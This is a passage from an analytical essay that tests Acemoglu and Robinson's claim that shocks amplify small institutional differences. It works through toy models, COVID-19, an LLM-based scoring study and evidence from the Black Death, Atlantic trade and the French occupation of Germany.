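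This is an advance because the index could be shown to be wrong, for example if it stayed flat before large changes or peaked when none followed. But it still reflects only what the editors of one British newspaper chose to print. A language model trained on modern text may also have learned how the events of 1914 turned out, which could bias how it interprets articles from 1913.

### COVID-19 as a test

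In 2020 many commentators and scholars proposed that the COVID-19 pandemic was a critical juncture. It was a shock shared across countries, but whether it was a critical juncture turned out to depend on the institution in question, which early claims often didn't specify.

The expanded child tax credit in the United States is a clear example of a near miss, a change to the welfare state that almost became permanent. In 2021 Congress raised the credit, paid part of it monthly and extended the full amount to the poorest families. Child poverty that year was 5.2 per cent on the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, a record low. The House of Representatives voted to extend the scheme, but Democrats needed all their votes in an evenly divided Senate, and Joe Manchin refused his. The larger credit expired, and in 2022 child poverty was 12.4 per cent, close to its level before the pandemic.

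In the European Union, by contrast, Germany had long resisted large-scale common borrowing, but in July 2020 governments agreed to borrow up to €750 billion together for a recovery fund. They described it as a one-off. In 2025 they set up a €150 billion programme of defence loans, again financed by joint borrowing, which suggests that the practice is becoming established. Five or six years is still a short time in which to judge the legacy of the 2020 decision.

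The most visible change was the rise in working from home. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2023), in *The Evolution of Work from Home*, estimated that Americans were working 28 per cent of paid days at home, about four times the share in 2019. But this was mostly a change in working practice. Political and economic rules changed little, and the video software that made the shift possible was already in use.

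Hogan, Howlett and Murphy (2022) argued in *Re-thinking the Coronavirus Pandemic as a Policy Punctuation* that the term "critical juncture" lumped together several kinds of disruption. They thought the pandemic was better understood as clearing the way for policies and speeding them up. That describes remote work well and European borrowing less well. The broad claim in 2020 that the pandemic was a critical juncture could not be proved wrong, unlike the prediction that it would make child benefits permanent, which events contradicted.

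### A checklist for use beforehand

The definitions above, taken together, suggest three questions that somebody could ask about a named institution before knowing the outcome.

1. Have constraints visibly loosened? Signs include officials who can no longer enforce a rule, governments seriously discussing what they ruled out a year earlier, and wide disagreement in surveys about which rules will apply in five years. A shock alone is not enough.
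2. Do real alternatives have backers? There should be a draft law, a rival plan or an organised movement, with people behind it who have some chance of winning. An option that exists only in an essay doesn't count.
3. Is there a plausible mechanism that would fix the result? The new arrangement should give some group the power, money or habits to defend it, in ways that would make reversal costly.

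The American child credit met the first two conditions in 2021 but was weak on the third, because it had an expiry date and its beneficiaries had little time to organise. European borrowing met all three, because the bonds take decades to repay and governments have to agree on how to fund the repayments. Both judgements rely on hindsight, so they illustrate the checklist but don't test it. Testing it would require recording the answers for many institutions in advance and counting the false alarms.

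## Why one shock can push similar societies apart

Acemoglu and Robinson's third claim is that some shocks greatly widen the gap between similar societies. Two similar societies would normally respond to the same event in similar ways, leaving the gap roughly unchanged. To widen it, a shock must amplify small imbalances that would otherwise have faded.

A simple equation shows what this involves. It is only an illustration and does not come from Acemoglu and Robinson. Let y be a society's distance from an even balance of power between its elite and its citizens, positive when citizens have the upper hand and negative when the elite does. It changes at this speed:

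dy/dt = a·y − y³

If a is negative, any imbalance shrinks. If a is positive, a small imbalance reinforces itself until the y³ term, which is negligible while y is small, stops its growth. Suppose a is −1 in ordinary times and +1 during a shock, and that societies A and B start at +0.02 and −0.02. Five units of time into the shock, A is near +0.95 and B near −0.95. The gap has grown from 0.04 to 1.9, although both societies followed the same rule and experienced the same shock.

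Amplification alone does not make the gap last, however. If a returns to −1 when the shock ends, then after five more units both societies are within 0.005 of an even balance, closer than they were at the start.

Luck can also reverse the two societies' paths. If a chance event, such as a lost battle, moves A by −0.05 at the start of the shock, A begins at −0.03 and ends near −0.98. An equal push in the other direction would send B to +0.98. So even an observer who had measured both societies perfectly just before the shock could have predicted the wrong outcome. Three units later, the same event would only move A from 0.37 to 0.32, and A would still reach 0.93 by the end.

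The shock keeps two societies apart for as long as it lasts only if they start on opposite sides of a dividing line, here zero. If A starts at +0.02 and a third society at +0.06, the gap between them widens to about 0.4 after three units, but it shrinks to 0.05 by the fifth and then disappears.

The equation simply assumes that a changes sign. A theory has to explain why a plague or a new technology would have that effect.

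### Why a shock raises both the gain and the fear

In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu analyzes this with a diagram he calls the utility-technology possibilities frontier. The horizontal axis measures how well off the poor are, and the vertical axis how well off the rich are. The rich hold power at the start. The frontier is a curve showing the best combinations the society can reach, given its institutions and the technologies it could choose to develop.

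A society can move along the curve, so that one group gains at the other's expense, for instance when unions weaken or firms invest in automation. The whole curve can also shift. Extractive institutions move it inwards by discouraging investment and invention. The curve also bends back on itself, because an elite that takes too much can end up with less than if it had taken a smaller share.

Better institutions raise prosperity a little in ordinary times and much more during a critical juncture, when new opportunities arise that only some institutions let people exploit. A country where outsiders could not start businesses lost relatively little before factories and railways existed, and a great deal afterwards. Acemoglu uses this to explain why institutional differences that had mattered little for prosperity began to matter greatly in the nineteenth century.

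A larger gain from reform may not make it more attractive to the elite, because the gain may go to other groups. In the lecture's diagram, the rich are worse off after reform than under extraction, even at a juncture. They could make up the loss by redistributing some of the gains to themselves, but only if they stayed in power. The shock makes that less certain, because new industries enrich other groups and can cause discontent.

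A simplified version of the lecture's calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the two effects interact. An elite receives 10 a year if it blocks reform. Allowing reform gives it 11 a year if it keeps power and 6 if it loses power. The risk of losing power is 25 per cent in country A and 30 per cent in country B. Reform is worth 9.75 a year on average to A's elite and 9.5 to B's. Both amounts are less than 10, so both elites block reform.

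A new technology now raises the payoff from 11 to 15 and doubles the risk in both countries, to 50 per cent in A and 60 per cent in B. Reform is worth 10.5 to A's elite, which accepts it, and 9.6 to B's, which still refuses. The initial five-point difference in risk, which had no effect on policy before, now leads the two countries to different policies.

The result depends on the size of the shock. If the risk had risen by only half, both elites would have accepted reform, and if it had tripled, both would have refused. Amplification occurs only when the shock leaves the two countries on opposite sides of the point where reform stops being worth the risk, which here is about 56 per cent. A common shock can therefore also leave countries more alike, and the theory needs to predict when it will. The example also illustrates a paradox Acemoglu points out, that elites may be more willing to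 reform when they feel secure.

Country B's institutions may also get worse. Its elite may respond with more surveillance and repression, or take the new opportunities for itself, as Egypt's generals did by becoming business owners. Resistance can also turn into civil war and destroy the state, as in Syria and Libya after the Arab Spring. The lecture therefore includes a frontier inside the original one for countries that decline in these ways.

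In economics, "comparative statics" is the study of how an outcome changes when one outside condition changes. Economists usually hope the effect always goes in the same direction, as when a higher petrol tax reduces driving. Acemoglu argues that institutions have "conditional comparative statics", meaning that the same change can improve them in one country and worsen them in another, depending on where each country started.

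### The contest between state and society

Acemoglu and Robinson developed this idea in their book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), which plots a country's history as a path on a graph, with the power of society on the horizontal axis and the power of the state on the vertical axis. Liberty lasts only in a corridor where a strong state faces a society strong enough to check it. They call the state inside the corridor a Shackled Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. The Despotic Leviathan, which dominates society, lies above the corridor. Two weaker states lie below it: the Absent Leviathan, which barely exists, and the Paper Leviathan, which has a constitution and ministries but cannot enforce its decisions.

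Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, modelled this picture as a game between the elite and society. The elite controls the state and invests in its capacity to tax, administer and coerce, while society invests in its capacity to organise and act together. Both capacities range from 0 to 1 and decline without upkeep. The two sides then fight over the country's whole income. The side with more capacity usually wins, but not always, because the outcome is partly random.

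The results depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is that a little extra capacity is most likely to decide the fight when the two sides are evenly matched, so both invest heavily then, and less when one side is so far ahead that extra effort rarely changes the result. The second is that capacity is more expensive to build from a low base. A government setting up its first tax on goods has to train, pay, monitor and station officials across the country, while adding a second tax is much cheaper.

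The model therefore has three stable outcomes. If the elite and society begin with similar capacity, each keeps building to match the other, and both reach full capacity in an inclusive state. If the elite begins far ahead, society gives up and its capacity falls to zero, which leaves a despotic state. That state stops short of full capacity because an elite without a rival has little reason to keep building. If society begins far ahead, the state's capacity falls to zero.

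A worked example shows how a shock moves a society from one outcome to another. The numbers are invented, but they follow the structure of the model. For each side:

- value of extra capacity = ½ × (1 + cos(π × gap between the two sides))
- investment = (value − 0.05 − shortfall below 0.35) ÷ 2.5, or zero if that is negative
- change in capacity = investment − 0.1

The value is 1 when the sides are level, 0.5 when they are 0.5 apart, and 0 when they are as far apart as possible. Suppose a war suddenly adds 0.2 to state capacity in three countries.

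| Society's capacity | State's capacity | Outcome without the war | Outcome with the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | Weak state | Weak state |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | Weak state | Inclusive state |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | Inclusive state | Despotic state |

In the third country, the gap before the war is 0.4, so the value of extra capacity is about 0.65. Society is 0.15 short of the threshold and invests 0.18, which is more than the 0.1 that wears away, so it grows. The war widens the gap to 0.6 and cuts the value to about 0.35. Society now invests only 0.06 and starts to shrink, which widens the gap further. The war strengthens the state at first, but its capacity eventually settles at about 0.63 instead of 1.

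In the earlier equation, the shock amplified differences by changing the rule by which societies moved, and the gap closed when the old rule returned. Here the war only moves a country to a new position under the same rule. The effect can outlast the war because each of the three outcomes sustains itself in ordinary times. An even balance leads to the inclusive state in the contest, with dividing lines on either side of it, whereas in the equation it was the point from which societies tipped one way or the other.

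Acemoglu and Robinson match the three outcomes to Montenegro, Switzerland and Prussia. The Habsburg threat pushed the Swiss cantons to unite, while the Thirty Years' War, they argue, tipped Prussia towards despotism. Montenegro's continual wars with the Ottomans were not enough to make its clans accept a state.

Their most surprising prediction is that inclusive states end up with more capacity than despotic ones, and they test it with tax revenue. Prussia collected about 5 per cent of national income in 1860, and they put the Swiss figure at about 10 per cent. But the Swiss central government collected only about 1.8 per cent in that period. The rest is their estimate of what the cantons raised, based partly on the ratio of local to federal taxes since 1965 because they found no cantonal figures for the time. The prediction may be right, but this is weak evidence for it.

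The three outcomes also depend on how much the players care about the future. In the basic model they care only about the current fight, and all three outcomes are still possible if they look ahead but are impatient enough. If they are patient enough, every country ends up with an inclusive state, and a war that moves a country across the plane has no lasting effect. Acemoglu and Robinson think impatience is realistic because ruling families die out and rival powers destroy states.

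In the Nobel lecture, however, patience makes an elite resist reform more, because the more it cares about the future, the more it fears losing power for good. The two models cover different decisions, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but together they leave it unclear whether longer time horizons would help or hurt at a juncture.

### Placing countries with language models

*The Narrow Corridor* describes countries' histories but doesn't plot them, because that would require numerical estimates of the power of state and society in every period. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, tried to produce such estimates for twelve countries. Four models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, rated each country decade by decade, starting in 1789 for some countries and ending in 2020.

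In response to a first prompt, the model lists the events and trends of the decade that strengthened or weakened the state or society. It then receives a second prompt containing that list, the scores for earlier decades and a description of what each score from 0 to 10 means, and gives new scores for the state and society. For Britain in 1829–38, the Anthropic model listed the Metropolitan Police, the Reform Act of 1832 and the beginnings of Chartism, among other things. It raised society's score from 6.5 to 7.5 and the state's from 7.5 to 8. The whole exercise cost about $15.

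The models placed most countries where the book would. Britain stayed in the corridor, while China and Iran moved above it after their revolutions. Chile left the corridor with the 1973 coup and returned after 1990. Lebanon and Somalia had weak states and stronger societies. The main exception was Zambia. Songhori had expected it to be a Paper Leviathan, but the models placed it inside the corridor, and the reason given in their output was its multiparty democracy since 1991.

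These results are less reassuring than they look, because the model was probably repeating, at least in part, the conclusions of Acemoglu and Robinson's book. The prompt names the book and instructs the model to place the country in the book's plane. In the British example, the model's list of events ends with a note that Acemoglu and Robinson use this period as a case of balanced growth within the corridor, and this note is then included in the scoring prompt. The corridor's boundaries are also drawn only for illustration, so there is no exact rule for deciding whether a country is inside it.

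Songhori compares the scores with V-Dem, a large database of expert ratings of political systems. The scores for society follow V-Dem's civil-society index quite closely in some countries, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for China and 0.87 for France. But two series that both rise over a century will correlate even if the timing of their changes is unrelated, so comparing changes from decade to decade is a better test. The correlation between those changes falls to 0.66 for China, 0.40 for France and 0.21 for Britain.

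For the state, the decade-to-decade correlation is close to zero in several countries, including Britain and France. This is partly because the V-Dem measure used here covers only control over territory, which hardly changes in established states. Songhori also warns that V-Dem is almost certainly in the models' training data, so even close agreement would not show that the scores are accurate.

The four models agreed moderately about which decades brought changes. Songhori measures this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 and treat 0.67 to 0.8 as tentative. The overall alpha is 0.68 for the state, and the paper gives both 0.66 and 0.70 for society. For the Indian state it is only 0.16. Translating the prompts into a country's own language moved the country's position by an average of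 0.3 to 0.5 points in the five countries tested, so wording matters less than the choice of model.

Such scores could give historians a quick first draft to correct, which is roughly what Songhori recommends. They are much less useful as measurements of where countries stood before a shock. The prompts tell the models not to judge a period by how things turned out later, but hindsight can still bias them, as it can bias the model that classified old articles from the Times. The scores would also need to be unusually precise, because in this theory small differences decide the outcome. An error of half a point could put a country on the wrong side of a boundary.

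### What the contest model rules out

In the contest model, the same shock can produce a weak, a despotic or an inclusive state, so the model can fit almost any history if the historian chooses the starting point afterwards. For example, Acemoglu and Robinson write that it is "plausible to believe" Prussia was in or near the inclusive region before the Thirty Years' War, but they do not measure its position. If Prussia had become a republic, the same starting point would have seemed just as plausible, and the war would have counted as a smaller shock.

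The model does rule out some outcomes once the starting points are known. If two countries with equally strong societies get the same push towards a stronger state, the one whose state was already stronger should be more likely to become despotic and less likely to stay weak. Acemoglu and Robinson also predict that a despotic path becomes harder to leave the longer a country stays on it, so they doubt that economic modernisation will lead China smoothly to democracy.

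To predict how a country will respond to a shock, researchers would need to know its position, the size of the push and the location of the dividing lines before they see the result. Nobody has measured all of these for any historical case, and Acemoglu considers it an open question when junctures improve institutions, provoke more resistance or destroy the state. The prediction about two countries with equally strong societies is easier to test. Researchers need only rank states by their strength before the shock, using records made at the time, and check whether the stronger ones turned despotic more often.

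## Tests against history: the Black Death, Atlantic trade and French occupation

Testing the claim that shocks amplify differences requires an interaction test, which is a test of whether the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Researchers use one in a drug trial to find out whether a treatment works better in older patients. Here the two factors are the shock and the institutions a society had before it, so one such test would be to check whether stronger states turned despotic more often after the same shock.

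Much of the evidence that institutions matter shows only that places with better rules in the past are richer today. We would expect this if good rules helped a little in every century, with or without shocks. The table below uses invented figures for growth in the urban share of the population over three centuries, in percentage points.

| | Rulers faced weak limits beforehand | Rulers faced strong limits beforehand |
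|---|---|---|
| Countries the shock missed | 3 | 5 |
| Countries the shock reached | 4 | 12 |

Strong limits on rulers go with 2 extra points of growth where the shock missed and 8 where it struck. The interaction is the difference between those two numbers, 6 points. If the bottom row had read 7 and 9 instead, the shock and the limits would both have mattered, but the interaction would have been zero and the shock would have amplified nothing. As an equation, with the shock and the limits each equal to 0 or 1:

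growth = 3 + 1 × shock + 2 × limits + 6 × shock × limits

Acemoglu and Robinson's third claim is that the last number is large. Estimating it takes more than a list of countries that did well. The shock has to be about equally strong in each society it reaches, or outcomes may differ only because some places were hit harder. Institutions have to be measured as they were before the shock, preferably by someone who isn't influenced by knowing which countries later prospered. It also helps to have countries that the shock missed, because without them nobody can tell whether good institutions would have been just as beneficial in normal times. And the earlier differences have to be small, since very different societies would be expected to react differently to a plague.

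What Acemoglu calls conditional comparative statics would appear in the data as an interaction. He and his co-authors have looked for one, or something close to it, in three episodes of European history.

### The Black Death

Plague reached Europe in 1347 and killed 30 to 60 per cent of the population within about four years, according to estimates cited in *Pandemics and Political Development* (Gingerich and Vogler, 2021). It left fields, ploughs and mills intact, so workers suddenly became scarce relative to them. In western Europe real wages stayed higher for roughly 250 years, and landlords had to reduce what they demanded from peasants.

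English landlords resisted at first. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 tried to hold wages at the level of 1346 and punished workers who left an employer before their term was up. In 1381, after a series of poll taxes, rebels from Kent and Essex entered London and demanded an end to serfdom, the system that tied peasants to a lord's land and obliged them to work for him. The authorities killed their leader, Wat Tyler, and suppressed the revolt. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the government then stopped trying to enforce the statute, serfdom withered, and a freer labour market took its place. This account is slightly oversimplified, because Parliament passed another law restricting labourers' movement in 1388. Empty farms probably did as much as the revolt to end serfdom, since lords who could not find tenants on the old terms had to offer better ones.

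Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the same shock had the opposite result in eastern Europe. Landlords there were slightly better organised and held somewhat larger estates, and the towns peasants could flee to were smaller. The lords took over more land and tightened their hold on the people who worked it, a change historians call the second serfdom. In Mecklenburg, in north-eastern Germany, peasants owed a few days of unpaid work a year in 1500 and three days a week by 1600.

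### Why scarce labour can raise or lower coercion

Economists have good arguments that scarce labour could either free peasants or bind them to the land. In 1970 Evsey Domar argued that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but not all three. Where land is plentiful, free peasants can farm for themselves and will not work for a landlord for less than they could earn that way. Landowners who want to live off other people's labour therefore need the state to stop peasants from leaving. By this logic, the plague should have revived serfdom in England too, because it made land plentiful everywhere. Domar acknowledged that England was a problem for his theory.

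The opposing argument is that scarce workers can bargain. A peasant whose neighbours have died can find a better offer on the next manor, and his lord has to match it to keep him.

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky combined the two arguments in a 2011 model. A lord needs a peasant's effort to bring in a harvest and pays him only if the harvest succeeds. He must also offer enough to stop the peasant from running away. Force, such as guards or laws against fugitives, makes running away less attractive, which lets the lord pay less. Force saves him more when the peasant works harder, because a successful harvest, and so a payment, is then more likely. The lord wants more effort when the harvest is valuable and settles for less when the peasant is expensive to keep. He therefore uses more force when the harvest is more valuable and less when the peasant has better alternatives.

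In the model's main case, how much force the lord uses depends only on the gap between what the harvest is worth to him and what the peasant could get elsewhere. To take invented numbers, suppose the harvest is worth 10 and the peasant could get 6 elsewhere, so the gap is 4. The plague then raises the value of the harvest to 13 in two districts. In the first, which has growing towns nearby, the peasant's alternative rises to 11, the gap shrinks to 2, and the lord uses less force. In the second, which has no such towns, the alternative rises only to 7, the gap widens to 6, and the lord uses more force. The same shock could therefore free peasants in one place and bind them in another.

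A peasant's alternative to staying also depends on what other lords do. If every lord in a district catches runaways and sends them back, a peasant gains little by leaving, so each lord's use of force makes it easier for the others to underpay. This would help a small initial difference between regions grow.

Studies of other places have not settled which effect is usually stronger. Gingerich and Vogler note that research on Bohemia largely supports Domar's argument, while research on Caribbean sugar colonies fits the view that better alternatives reduce coercion.

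### Did the plague hit everyone equally?

Gingerich and Vogler instead think the size of the shock was decisive in Europe's split. When many workers die, guarding each survivor becomes very expensive, and lords who have agreed not to poach one another's labourers are tempted to break the agreement to save their crops. The agreement collapses and wages rise. When few die, the agreement holds, and lords can keep or increase the burdens on peasants.

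They tested this in the German-speaking lands, where deaths varied enormously. Bremen lost between half and two-thirds of its people, Nuremberg only about a tenth. Since labourers could move, a town's own losses may not have mattered much if nearby places had people to spare, so Gingerich and Vogler gave each location a score that takes in the outbreaks around it:

exposure = sum over all outbreaks of mortality × (1 − distance)ᵏ

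Distance runs from 0 to 1, and a larger k makes distant outbreaks count for less. A town at a distance of 0.1 that lost half its people adds 0.36 to the exposure score if k is 3, but only 0.10 if k is 15. The study used five values of k to check that the results did not depend on this choice, then expressed exposure in standard deviations, which measure its typical spread.

The most direct evidence comes from towns soon after the plague. Among 325 towns, those with one standard deviation more exposure had 38 to 77 per cent higher odds of introducing elections for mayors, councils or other local offices between 1300 and 1500. But Gingerich and Vogler had full background data for only 86 towns, and when they added those controls, the association was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in two of the five versions of the analysis.

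The later evidence is statistically stronger, though further in time from the Black Death. In 1816 about 1.7 per cent of Prussian farms were larger than 189 acres, and the share was about one percentage point lower where exposure to the plague had been one standard deviation higher. In the German election of 1871, the same difference in exposure was associated with a vote share 11 to 14 points lower for the Conservative Party, which defended the landed nobility. Districts that had suffered more in the 1340s also gave the Nazis fewer votes in 1930 and July 1932.

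These results are hard to interpret because the exposure score largely reflects distance from the worst outbreaks, which were in the west and south. Anything else that changes gradually from west to east could produce a similar pattern. For example, German settlers had arrived later in the east, and the land there suited large grain estates. Gingerich and Vogler control for towns in 1300, rivers, ports and altitude, and their main results hold up in many further checks, including one for whether a district was Prussian. Their linear model also assumes that each additional unit of exposure has the same effect, although their theory suggests that coercion should collapse once the shock passes a certain size.

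The problem for Acemoglu and Robinson goes beyond a disagreement about method. They argue that places hit by the same shock diverged because of small differences in their rules. Gingerich and Vogler offer a rival explanation, having found that places with different shocks had different outcomes, though they did not test whether the plague's effect depended on earlier institutions. Evidence from outside Germany also suggests that the shock was uneven. In 2022 a team led by Adam Izdebski used ancient pollen to trace how much land Europeans were farming, and found signs of collapse in Scandinavia, France and south-western Germany but not in Poland or the Baltic countries.

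In another study of German cities, *Political Competition and Economic Divergence*, Dittmar and Bosshart come closer to an interaction test. They found that eastern and western cities were similarly developed economically before the plague, although the west was already more politically fragmented. Afterwards, construction and manufacturing in the east fell by a third relative to earlier trends and to western cities. Rules for local self-government advanced only in the west. This is the sequence Acemoglu and Robinson describe, in which a political difference that had little economic effect begins to matter after a shock.

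But if the plague was also milder in the east, the two groups of cities differed in both their politics and how badly the plague hit them. Gingerich and Vogler could then reply that a mild plague let lords keep the countryside unfree, which would also have held back the towns. Adding more cities doesn't solve this, because there are still only two regions. A better test would look for badly hit areas in the east and lightly hit ones in the west, and compare the power of their lords before 1348.

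### The second serfdom came late

Timing is another problem. Poland's parliament restricted peasants' right to leave their villages in 1496, about a century and a half after the plague, and Russia finished binding its serfs by law in 1649, three centuries after it. A cause can take that long to work, but other causes also have time to intervene.

The grain trade is the leading candidate for another cause of the divergence between eastern and western Europe. In the sixteenth century, growing western cities bought large amounts of rye from around the Baltic, and landlords with river access could sell as much as their peasants produced. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, this raises the value of the harvest without improving the peasants' alternatives, so lords use more force. Acemoglu and Robinson include the trade in their account. This makes the account more plausible, but it also means that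 eastern Europe was responding to a second shock, which affected the west differently because western cities were buying the grain.

The weakness of some rulers also mattered. In 1653 the Elector of Brandenburg confirmed the nobles' powers over their peasants in return for taxes to pay for his army. A ruler who needed the nobles' money less might have protected the peasants, if only to tax them himself. Bargains like this depended on wars and royal finances largely unrelated to the Black Death.

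The Black Death also can't count as a successful prediction for *Why Nations Fail*, because the book's explanation closely resembles one that historians had been debating for decades. In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner used the contrast between east and west to attack the idea that population changes determine economic arrangements. Population had fallen on both sides of Europe with opposite outcomes, so he argued that the explanation had to be the balance of power between lords and peasants. Western German villages had long managed common land and bargained over dues, and had learned to act together. Eastern villages were newer, had often been settled under the direction of lords, and had less practice in resisting. Brenner also thought the differences between east and west were deep, while Acemoglu and Robinson's theory requires them to have been slight.

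### Atlantic trade

The opening of the sea routes to the Americas and Asia in the 1490s is a better test. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson measured both the shock and the institutions that preceded it, and estimated their interaction directly.

In *The Rise of Europe* (2005), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson compared 24 European countries at eight dates between 1300 and 1850. They measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns, because income figures for the period are little more than educated guesses. They classed Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain as Atlantic traders. In 1500 about 10 per cent of people in these countries lived in towns, slightly less than in the rest of western Europe. By 1850 the figure was 24.5 per cent, against 17 per cent elsewhere in western Europe.

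"The Rise of Europe" measured early institutions by scoring the limits on each ruler's power from 1 (no regular limits) to 7 (others had at least as much authority as the ruler in most matters) and averaging each country's scores for 1400 and 1500. Most of the information came from a historical encyclopedia. The shock was the volume of European trade through the Atlantic, in voyages a year. It was the same for all five Atlantic traders at any given date, so a country did not get a larger shock just because its own merchants did well.

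Between 1500 and 1800 the number of voyages rose about 42-fold, an increase of 3.74 in its natural logarithm. The interaction coefficient is 0.021, so the difference in urban growth between a trader that started with a score of 3, like the Netherlands, and one that started with 1 is

0.021 × (3 − 1) × 3.74 = 0.157

or 15.7 percentage points. The same estimates imply that the trade boom added about 12 points to the urban share of a country that began at 3, added about 4 points at a score of 2, and took away nearly 4 at a score of 1. Giving every country equal weight, rather than counting populous ones more heavily, reduces the 15.7 points to 12.7.

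The third claim is about institutions as well as prosperity, so changes in limits on rulers test it more directly. Estimates that use the later scores as the outcome imply that Atlantic trade widened a two-point gap in early limits by about 3.3 points between 1500 and 1800, or 1.9 if all countries are weighted equally. There is little sign that early limits grew stronger on their own outside the Atlantic trade. In the rest of western Europe, the average score fell from 2.0 in 1500 to 1.4 in 1700. This fits the idea that differences tend to fade unless something amplifies them.

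The mechanism Acemoglu and colleagues propose depends on who made the profits. The Castilian crown controlled trade with its colonies through the House of Trade in Seville, and Portugal's crown monopolised the spice trade. In both countries, the crown and its allies therefore took most of the early gains. In England, Parliament blocked many attempts to create royal monopolies, and by 1600 almost anyone with money could become a merchant. Many who did well wanted firmer protection against the king.

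Profits from Atlantic trade were small relative to the economy but large enough to affect politics. Trade with the rest of the world was less than 4 per cent of western Europe's output before 1800, so profits alone can't explain why the region grew. But Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that British merchants and planters made about £200,000 a year from long-distance trade in the first half of the seventeenth century, enough to pay for 10,000 soldiers at about £20 each. Each side in the English Civil War of the 1640s fielded armies of 10,000 to 20,000. The Earl of Warwick, who had once made at least £50,000 in a year from raiding enemy ships with a royal licence, used his fortune and naval experience against the king. In 1688 merchants gave William of Orange perhaps £800,000, and his invasion led to a monarchy under parliamentary control.

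The growth of individual cities supports this account. Atlantic ports in Spain and Portugal expanded, but the two countries' other cities grew more slowly than inland cities elsewhere in western Europe. In Britain, growth spread well beyond the ports.

### How far to trust the Atlantic result

The sample has 192 observations, but these include repeated observations of the same countries, such as eight of the Netherlands. Only five countries are Atlantic traders, and the interaction depends on comparing them with one another. When the researchers left out Britain, the average advantage of Atlantic traders in 1850 fell from 8.5 to 4.3 percentage points of urban share. The drop is understandable, since Britain grew fastest, but it shows how much one country can affect the result. With only five traders, almost any other feature that the Dutch and English shared and the Spanish and Portuguese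 lacked could produce the same interaction.

The average advantage of the Atlantic traders remains when the researchers control for Protestantism, wars, Roman heritage and distance from the equator. Countries with good prospects may have chosen to trade, so the researchers also replaced the list of traders with a geographical measure, the length of a country's Atlantic coast relative to its area, and found similar results. But this measure does not address whether they scored early institutions correctly.

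The scores are the most vulnerable part of the result, because Acemoglu and colleagues knew which countries had succeeded when they assigned the scores, and relied on histories by people who knew it too. They say that the results hold with three alternative scores devised earlier by J. Bradford De Long and Andrei Shleifer, which is some reassurance, though De Long and Shleifer also worked with hindsight. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that historians now regard Spanish absolutism as less complete than they once did, but reply that the Spanish crown could still create monopolies and raise taxes in ways that English monarchs could not.

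In a 2023 article António Henriques and Nuno Palma relied less on judgement, comparing how often parliaments met, how often governments imposed extraordinary taxes or debased the coinage, and what governments paid to borrow. They found no evidence that institutions in Spain and Portugal were worse than England's until at least the English Civil War of the 1640s. If they are right, the difference that Atlantic trade was supposed to amplify may not have existed in 1500. It could have appeared during the boom, or the important difference may have been who controlled overseas trade rather than general limits on rulers.

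The timing of the Dutch revolt fits the Atlantic trade argument poorly. The revolt against the Spanish Habsburgs began in 1572, but the Dutch did not seek direct access to Asia and the Americas until the 1590s. Holland's contribution to the war rose from 960,000 guilders in 1579 to five million in 1599, three years before merchants founded the Dutch East India Company. The researchers point out that the company's yearly profits were more than twice those of the Baltic grain trade, but they compare the company's profits from 1630 to 1670 with Baltic profits from the 1590s. Trade with Asia and the Americas may have helped the Dutch win and keep their independence, but their merchants were already powerful enough to rebel without it.

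The average gain in limits on rulers among Atlantic traders also came late. It was only about 0.3 points in 1700 and 1750, then about 2 points in 1800, after the revolution in France, the most populous of the five. This timing fits poorly with the idea that trade profits steadily forced concessions from monarchs. The French improvement doesn't explain the interaction, however, because France began as an absolutist state, so its late gain should make early limits look less important.

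### French occupation of Germany

After the French Revolution, French armies began occupying parts of western Germany in the 1790s. They stayed for nearly two decades in the Rhineland and for shorter periods in some other regions, while the rest of Germany was never occupied. Where they ruled, they abolished the remains of serfdom, broke the power of the guilds that restricted entry to many trades, and introduced equality before the law. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011), by Acemoglu, Davide Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson, compares 19 German territories with different experiences of occupation.

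They argue that the French chose where to go for military and geographical reasons, such as securing a frontier on the Rhine, rather than for a region's economic prospects. If so, the length of occupation affected later growth mainly through the reforms. They used the length of occupation to predict how long each territory had lived under the reforms, then tested whether towns grew faster where the predicted time was longer. This method, known as instrumental variables, is meant to address the problem that territories already on the way to prosperity may have reformed more eagerly. They found that the reformed areas grew faster, mostly after 1850.

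The delay fits the claim that institutions matter more when new opportunities appear. Industrial technology is the common shock, and the reformed institutions were already in place when it arrived. The test is less relevant to drift, because an army created the institutional differences.

Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley rejected this account in a 2016 article. They argued that the study misrepresented which German territories had reformed and when, that reform in the German states had roots older than the French invasion, and that the invasion was therefore not a sudden break from which to date industrial growth. Regional conditions could also explain the growth gap. The Rhineland had textile and metal industries before the French came, and the coalfields of the nearby Ruhr became valuable at about the time the gap opened. Saxony, which the French never ruled directly, kept its guilds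 until the 1860s and still became one of Germany's leading industrial regions.

Prussia also complicates the comparison, because it began abolishing serfdom in 1807 and opened up most trades over the next few years, after Napoleon had defeated it. This can fairly be counted as an indirect effect of the French, but it means that some unoccupied territories had reforms of their own. Most of the remaining restrictions on trades disappeared throughout northern Germany in 1869, so much of the urban growth that the study attributes to different rules came after the rules had become alike. Early reform could still explain that growth if it gave some places a head start, but the study does not show how the head start lasted.

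Later work with more detailed data has supported the economic finding. Alexander Donges, Jean-Marie Meier and Rui Silva found that around 1900 the counties with the longest French occupation produced more than twice as many patents per head as unoccupied counties. Chance is a less likely explanation here because they compared counties rather than 19 territories. But they studied the same occupation, so the Rhineland's other advantages could still explain the difference.

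### How small were the small differences?

Atlantic trade is the strongest of the three tests, because it is the only one that combines a common shock, a score for earlier institutions and a direct estimate of the interaction between them. The French occupation is a better source of differences in institutions, since foreign generals were less likely than local politicians to be responding to a region's economic prospects, but it tests only the later part of Acemoglu and Robinson's third claim. The Black Death is the best known test but the weakest evidence, because the plague's severity varied and nobody has tested its interaction with earlier institutions across enough separate regions.

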